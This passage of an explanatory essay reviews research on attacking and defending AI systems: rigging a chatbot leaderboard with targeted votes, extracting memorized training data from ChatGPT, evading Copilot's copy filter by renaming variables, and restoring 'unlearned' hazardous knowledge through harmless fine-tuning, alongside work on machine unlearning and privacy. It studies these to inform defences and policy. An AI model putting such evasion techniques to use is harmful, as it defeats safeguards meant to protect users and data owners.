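The researchers ran the attack in a simulation built from about 1.7 million real votes. Moving one of the top five models by a single place took between 163 and 3,125 votes, and raising the fifth-placed model to first took 3,127. The chosen model seldom appears, so the attacker also has to ask many questions without voting. Raising the fifth-placed model to first needed 206,000 questions in all.

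Huang and colleagues compared defences by how much they would add to the cost of an attack:

cost = ⌈N/m⌉ × c_account + N × c_action + c_detector

N is the number of actions the attacker needs, m is the number the site allows per account, and the brackets mean rounding up. The other terms are the price of an account, the price of an action and the one-time cost of building the program that recognises the model. With no defences, only the last term matters, and it came to $440. The site had always had some protection against bots, so the real cost was higher.

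Raising the second-placed model to first place took 45,000 questions. If the site allowed 100 questions per account, an attacker would need 450 accounts. Requiring a login linked to a phone number raises the cost of each account, and requiring a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to stop bots, raises the cost of each action.

Choquette-Choo helped draft a defence that detects unusual voting. It calculates how likely an ordinary voter would be to cast a user's votes, then compares the result with those of simulated ordinary voters. It flags the user if fewer than 1% of the simulated voters have votes as unlikely as theirs, so it would also flag about 1% of honest users.

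The defence caught attackers who voted at random whenever their chosen model was absent, but not attackers who copied the public rankings in those votes. The researchers tried publishing slightly altered rankings to expose anyone who copied them. Altering the rankings more caught more attackers but made the leaderboard less accurate.

The team told the site's operators in August 2024, five months before publication, and the operators became co-authors. By the time the paper appeared, they were adding logins and CAPTCHAs. They said they knew of no real attempt to rig the rankings, although a careful attacker would have been hard to notice. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody could stop a rich attacker from hiring many real people to vote.

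### Does publication help attackers?

Publishing an attack can teach it to criminals, and the 90-day deadline works best when a company can repair the flaw in that time. OpenAI could quickly block one request, but it could not quickly remove what ChatGPT had memorized. Nasr and colleagues wrote that they believed it was "now safe to share this finding". By their own distinction between patching an attack and fixing the underlying flaw, this was true only of the particular attack, which had not worked on any other commercial model they tested. Readers also learned that ChatGPT still contained a lot of memorized text worth trying to extract.

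The attack might not have stayed secret for long. In early August 2023, before OpenAI received the draft, several other people noticed the same odd behaviour, though they did not realise that the output was training data. Nasr and colleagues also wanted to warn developers not to use language models with sensitive data without extreme precautions, and a private message to OpenAI would not have reached them.

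Huang and colleagues argued that their paper added little risk because other researchers had already raised similar problems. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025), a separate paper, described the same weakness in the same month. The argument about added risk is less convincing for dataset poisoning, since Carlini and colleagues knew of no earlier attack of that kind and publishing their work might have inspired one. But nobody has a list of everyone who downloads a public dataset, so warning them all privately would have been almost impossible.

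The three teams did not measure whether attackers used their papers, so their case for publishing depends on the defences that followed. Those defences were substantial for the leaderboard and six of the datasets but much narrower for ChatGPT.

### Privacy beyond memorization

Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position: Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!*, argue that privacy researchers pay too much attention to leaked training data. They point to other dangers, such as companies that keep users' conversations for years, AI agents that pass private information to outsiders, and models that infer personal facts from scattered clues. In one of their examples, ChatGPT's research tool found the name of someone's cat in a comment hidden in a web page's code. Some websites use such details to verify people who have forgotten their passwords.

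Mireshghallah and Li reviewed 1,322 privacy papers from 2016 to 2025 and found that 92% dealt with training data or with using cryptography to protect conversations. Less than 8% covered agents, inference and the gathering of scattered information. The 92% includes papers on topics other than memorization, so it somewhat overstates that part of their complaint. It also measures research effort, not how much harm each danger causes.

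The objection applies to the ChatGPT study because its method could confirm a leak only if the text was already on the public web, so it could not show that the model had revealed a secret. The study still matters for privacy, because a model trained on confidential records could leak them in the same way. But a person whose email address is already online may have more to fear from a tool that connects it to other information about them than from a model that repeats it.

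This criticism applies less to Choquette-Choo's wider work. The Gemini project dealt with leaks by AI agents, and the cybercrime paper dealt with inference from scattered clues. Mireshghallah and Li say researchers neglect both dangers. He also co-wrote *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems*, on leaks through the components around a model. The ChatGPT team likewise called for testing the whole system as well as the model inside it.

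Choquette-Choo did not lead the Gemini project or the cybercrime paper, and the papers he did lead are mostly about training data. None of the work described here deals with how companies obtain users' consent or how long they keep conversations, two issues that Mireshghallah and Li regard as central to privacy.

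## Why filters and unlearning fall short, and what follows for policy

As a student, Choquette-Choo had already worked on removing data from trained models, the problem that OpenAI's patch left unsolved. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) proposed a way to delete a person's data with less computation. He is one of its six student authors, who contributed equally and are listed alphabetically.

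### Retraining one shard

The surest way to delete a record is to discard the model and train a new one without it. This takes a lot of computation, especially if deletion requests keep arriving. Bourtoule and his co-authors instead split the training data into separate parts, called shards, and train one model on each. The models then vote on every answer. Each record is in only one shard, so deleting it requires retraining only one model.

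Suppose the hospital from the earlier example splits its million letters into 20 shards of 50,000, and Mr Okafor's letter is in shard 7. When he asks for its deletion, the hospital retrains model 7 on the other 49,999 letters, which is about a twentieth of the work of retraining every model. It can reduce the work further by dividing each shard into 50 slices, adding one slice at a time during training and keeping a copy of the model at each stage. If the letter is in slice 41, the hospital goes back to the copy it made after slice 40. On the paper's assumptions about training time, it repeats about 36% of the work for that shard. The average across all possible slices is about two thirds.

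The savings shrink as deletion requests accumulate, because the requests fall in different shards. Eight random requests would affect about seven of the 20 shards on average. With 20 shards of 50 slices each, Bourtoule and colleagues deleted eight records from a shopping dataset 4.63 times faster than by full retraining, and lost less than two percentage points of accuracy. On ImageNet, an image dataset that is much harder to learn, 39 deletions were only 1.36 times faster, and accuracy fell by 19.45 points because each model saw too little data. Starting from a model already trained on other images reduced the drop to about two points.

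Sharding can also make deletions more private. An attacker who compares a model before and after a deletion can sometimes work out whose record was deleted. In *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy* (2020), this attack worked less well against a system with five shards, probably because combining the shards' models dilutes the influence of any one record. Researchers still build on sharding for image classifiers, as in *Machine Unlearning for Class Removal through SISA-based Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2026).

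Sharding meets the strict definition of unlearning described earlier, but that definition covers only the model, not its output. If a letter from Mr Okafor's sister mentions the same door code, a text model trained without his letter could still learn the code from hers and output it, even though the deletion was complete. This matters more for a model that can write anything than it did for the classifiers in the 2019 experiments, which choose from a fixed list of labels.

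### Two aims under one name

*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) argues that people now use "unlearning" for two different aims, removal and suppression. The policy paper has 37 authors and lists Choquette-Choo as one of eight first authors. Cooper and Katherine Lee led the project.

A developer can remove data by retraining the model, by retraining one shard, or by adjusting the existing model until it approximately matches a retrained one, which usually gives only a probabilistic assurance. To suppress content, the developer can train the model further, edit it, give it standing instructions or add a filter. Removal is mostly impractical for large generative models. Retraining costs too much, and sharding works only if the developer planned for it from the start, so it can't be used on existing models such as Meta's Llama 3 405B. Most of what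 researchers call unlearning in these models is therefore suppression.

Bogen and colleagues identify five mismatches between what people want from unlearning and what the methods can do.

### A filter leaves the data in the model

The first mismatch is that suppression does not replace removal. Suppressed information may remain in the model and come out in another form, and a company that only suppresses it may not satisfy a law that requires removal.

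*Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates this with a filter that runs while the model is writing. Before each new token is added, the filter checks whether it would complete a ten-token run from the training data, and if so, the model must choose another. To keep the check fast, the researchers stored only runs that occurred at least ten times, since models are most likely to memorize repeated text. Choquette-Choo analysed the filter's compact lookup structure, which never misses a stored run but occasionally flags a harmless one.

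This filter blocks every exact copy of a stored run. The researchers tested it on the GPT-Neo models by supplying the first 50 tokens of a training passage and comparing the model's next 50 with the original. The filter made the output much less similar overall, but it still let through near copies, some of which differed from the original only in a misspelling, a change of punctuation or an "&" in place of "and".

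Tests that count only exact copies also understate memorization. When Ippolito and colleagues also counted near copies in unfiltered output, the number of memorized passages as much as doubled. They chose the threshold for a near copy by looking at examples and warn that it may include passages no human reader would call copied.

GitHub's programming assistant, Copilot, had a similar filter in public use. The filter blocked a famous function from the video game Quake when the researchers asked for it directly, but when they gave the variables French names, Copilot supplied the same function with those names. They still describe such filters as "necessary but not sufficient", so they object to relying on a filter alone. They sent the paper to GitHub and OpenAI before submitting it.

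Suppression can even conflict with removal. A filter that blocks Spiderman has to recognise him, so the company must keep some of the information that removal would delete. Similarly, a hospital that wants to block only Mr Okafor's door code has to keep a record of it.

### Retraining does not control the outputs

The second mismatch is that removal does not guarantee suppression. A developer could delete every document containing a phone number, and the model might still produce the number because it has learned from other numbers what phone numbers look like. This example is the weaker of the paper's two main ones, because a number produced by chance does little harm unless the model also connects it to its owner.

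The Spiderman example is stronger because it shows how hard it is to decide what to delete. A developer could remove every copyrighted image of Spiderman but leave in photographs of people in Spiderman costumes. Removing everything to do with comic books, spiders, red, blue and the human form might work, but it would ruin the model for many other purposes. CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences, can still draw a recognisable Mickey Mouse because some of those pictures were personal photographs of him, for example from Disney World.

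Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues tested the same problem with text in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025). Choquette-Choo is joint second author and one of the paper's two contacts. They trained a 1.6-billion-parameter model and found 151,598 passages of 50 tokens that it could complete exactly when given the first half. They then deleted every exact copy of these passages from the training data and trained a new model from scratch, which could still complete about 40% of them.

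They then tried a much stricter rule, deleting any stretch of text that shared five tokens in a row with one of the passages. This cut the share to about 1%, but it discarded roughly 31% of the training data, compared with 0.05% when only exact copies were deleted. This is the same choice as in the Spiderman example, between deleting too little and deleting too much.

The passages that survived were mostly mundane. The researchers searched for the sources of a random few and found near-duplicates of each in the training data. Many came from web pages built on a template, such as family-history pages that differ only in the surname. The passages that survived the strictest rule tended to be predictable patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), by a separate team, looked for memorized text in another model and also found many software licences and other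 boilerplate.

Liu and colleagues call the surviving passages "largely benign and rare" and found no sign that a model had reinvented a deleted text. The experiment therefore gives little reason to fear that a model will reconstruct a secret that appeared only once. The greater risk is to information that exists in several slightly different versions, such as an email that people have quoted and forwarded.

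Someone could also exploit this weakness. In a second experiment, the researchers trained existing models on damaged versions of recent texts, including a newspaper article and a company blog post, that shared no long run of tokens with the originals. Even when they replaced about half of the tokens at random, a model with only 0.5 billion parameters learned to complete one of the texts exactly. A developer who searched the training data for copied passages would have found nothing. Choquette-Choo and his co-authors conclude that unlearning alone, even by complete retraining, may not keep a given text out of a model's outputs.

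### What users bring to the model

The third mismatch is between a model and its outputs, which also depend on what the user types. If a developer deletes one patient's records but keeps those of similar people, a user who supplies the patient's address and other details might still get the model to infer the patient's state of health. Niloofar Mireshghallah, who complained that privacy researchers neglect inference, co-authored the paper.

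The fourth is that outputs are not the same as the uses people make of them. Bogen and colleagues apply both points to dangerous knowledge, because some researchers and official reports have proposed unlearning to stop models from helping with weapons. They accept that developers can remove some inherently dangerous information, such as the molecular structure of the smallpox virus. But ordinary school chemistry is enough to work out formulas for toxic molecules, and deleting all of it would make the model much less useful. A user can also supply deleted information in a prompt.

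How dangerous an answer is depends on who receives it. An explanation of a single chemical reaction is harmless to most people but might be the missing step for someone who already has the rest of a recipe. Developers often test unlearning with a set of multiple-choice questions on biological, chemical and computer security risks, but this test cannot detect that kind of help. Bogen and her co-authors also cite an experiment in which researchers made a model unlearn information about biological hazards, then restored its ability to answer by training it on unrelated, harmless material.

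These arguments show that unlearning cannot guarantee safety, but they do not rule out that it reduces risk. According to the paper, unlearning may make some unsafe outputs less likely, but the paper does not measure how much it might reduce risk. A safeguard that stops most novices could be worth having even if experts can get round it.

### Deleting one person's data can expose another's

The fifth mismatch is that unlearning can have unintended consequences. Deleting one set of facts may change how a model answers questions about other facts, and a filter meant to block Spiderman may also block parodies and other superheroes in similar colours.

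*Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues, 2025) found that the side effects can include new privacy leaks. Choquette-Choo is one of its two senior authors. The researchers inserted email addresses from the Enron collection into Wikipedia text, each address once, and fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, on the result. They then prompted the model with 25,000 snippets of web text and counted the addresses it produced.

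A model trained on half of the addresses leaked 57, while one trained on all of them leaked 283. Adding new addresses also exposed more of the old ones. The model trained on the full set leaked more than seven times as many of the first tenth of the addresses as a model trained on only that tenth.

Deletion also exposed new addresses. After removing every address that had leaked and retraining the model, the researchers had to repeat the process four times before the same prompts produced no more. The newly exposed addresses had already been unusually predictable to the original model, so they had probably been close to leaking. Removing a random tenth of the addresses had a similar effect. To check whether chance explained the new leaks, the researchers also retrained five models without deleting anything, and these exposed fewer new addresses than the models with deletions.

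The order of training also mattered, because some addresses leaked only after the model was later trained on similar names. The researchers found 177 such cases, and when they removed the overlapping text from the later training data, all but ten of the addresses stopped leaking. A developer who tests a model and then trains it further may therefore miss leaks of the older data.

Borkar and colleagues studied only email addresses, in fairly small models, and retrained the models fully after each deletion. Unlearning methods that need less compute might behave differently. The leaks also stopped after four rounds, at least for those prompts. The experiment therefore supports testing for leaks again after each deletion, but it doesn't justify refusing deletion requests.

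### Reasonable best efforts

*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* advises regulators to decide whether a particular law calls for removal or suppression, and researchers to test a method against that law instead of claiming that it makes models compliant in general. If a company used someone's data without consent, removal may be enough and a filter may be irrelevant. If the harm comes from what the public can see, suppression may matter more. In 2019, for example, the European Union's highest court required Google to hide certain search results from users in the EU, without necessarily deleting the underlying data. The court asked for measures that would prevent or at least "seriously discourage" people from finding the links.

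Even a clear duty to delete data can be hard to carry out. California's privacy law gives companies 45 days to answer a request, or 90 with an extension, and retraining a large model for every request would be impractical. Someone also has to decide what each request covers. If a person wants their images removed, the company needs a rule for family photographs and for pictures where the person is only in the background.

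Bogen and colleagues therefore recommend that judges and regulators define "reasonable best efforts" for each area of law. A regulator might expect a company to remove specified data and suppress related outputs, and then not seek a huge fine if the model still produced something similar. One way to judge suppression would be to measure how hard the information is to extract afterwards, including by deliberate attack.

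This standard is sensible but vague. The authors do not say how hard extraction must be, and the answer could decide a case. Copilot's filter would have passed a test that checked only for exact copies and failed one that used French variable names. A standard based on effort also suits developers, and many of the authors worked for Google or Microsoft, although others came from law schools and civil society.

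The advice is harder to apply to models that anyone can download, such as Gemma, because the model's developer cannot make other people run a filter. Each company that builds a product on such a model has to add its own filter.

### The case for wider use

Marino, Kurmanji and Lane (2025), in *Bridge the Gaps between Machine Unlearning and AI Regulation*, are more hopeful. They identify six ways unlearning could help companies comply with the EU's AI Act: improving accuracy, reducing bias, resisting attacks that reveal confidential data, undoing data poisoning, preventing other harmful outputs and respecting copyright.

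The case for unlearning is strongest when the goal is accuracy. If wrongly labelled examples have made a medical model unreliable, the developer only needs to make the model accurate enough, which it can check directly. It doesn't need to prove that every trace of those examples is gone. The lack of a guarantee therefore matters little here, although some studies suggest that removing only part of the bad data can backfire.

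Marino and colleagues concede that unlearning also has limits in its other uses. It cannot correct bias that comes from missing data, and most current unlearning methods fail against data poisoning. Differential privacy protects confidential data against attacks better than unlearning does, when training with it is feasible. Marino and colleagues also accept the Spiderman argument, and they think unlearning cannot undo a company's breach in training on work whose owner had opted out.

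Marino and his co-authors differ from Bogen and colleagues mainly over the prospects for research. They want scientists and lawmakers to close the gaps, while Bogen and colleagues think technical solutions are unlikely to improve much soon. Marino and his co-authors also define unlearning more narrowly, excluding filters and counting only methods that change the model itself. Some of the legal demand they describe will now come later, because the EU has postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by The National Law Review in July 2026.

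In *Forget Me Not?*, a Columbia law journal article, Hutson, Whitney and Conrad (2026) see a place for unlearning in enforcing privacy law. They want regulators to match the remedy to the harm, which could mean requiring a company to unlearn particular data or to destroy a whole model. They would also combine methods, using exact or certified removal for legally important requests and lighter filters for everyday use. Like Bogen and colleagues, they treat unlearning as one partial measure among several. This is not fully independent support, because they thank Bogen, Cooper and Lee for guidance.

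Their proposal gives regulators an option between doing nothing and ordering a company to destroy its model. But it relies on exact or certified removal for the most important requests, and developers of large generative models rarely have a method for either. Unless a developer has prepared for deletion before training, as Bourtoule and colleagues proposed, it must in practice retrain the model to comply with an order for exact removal.
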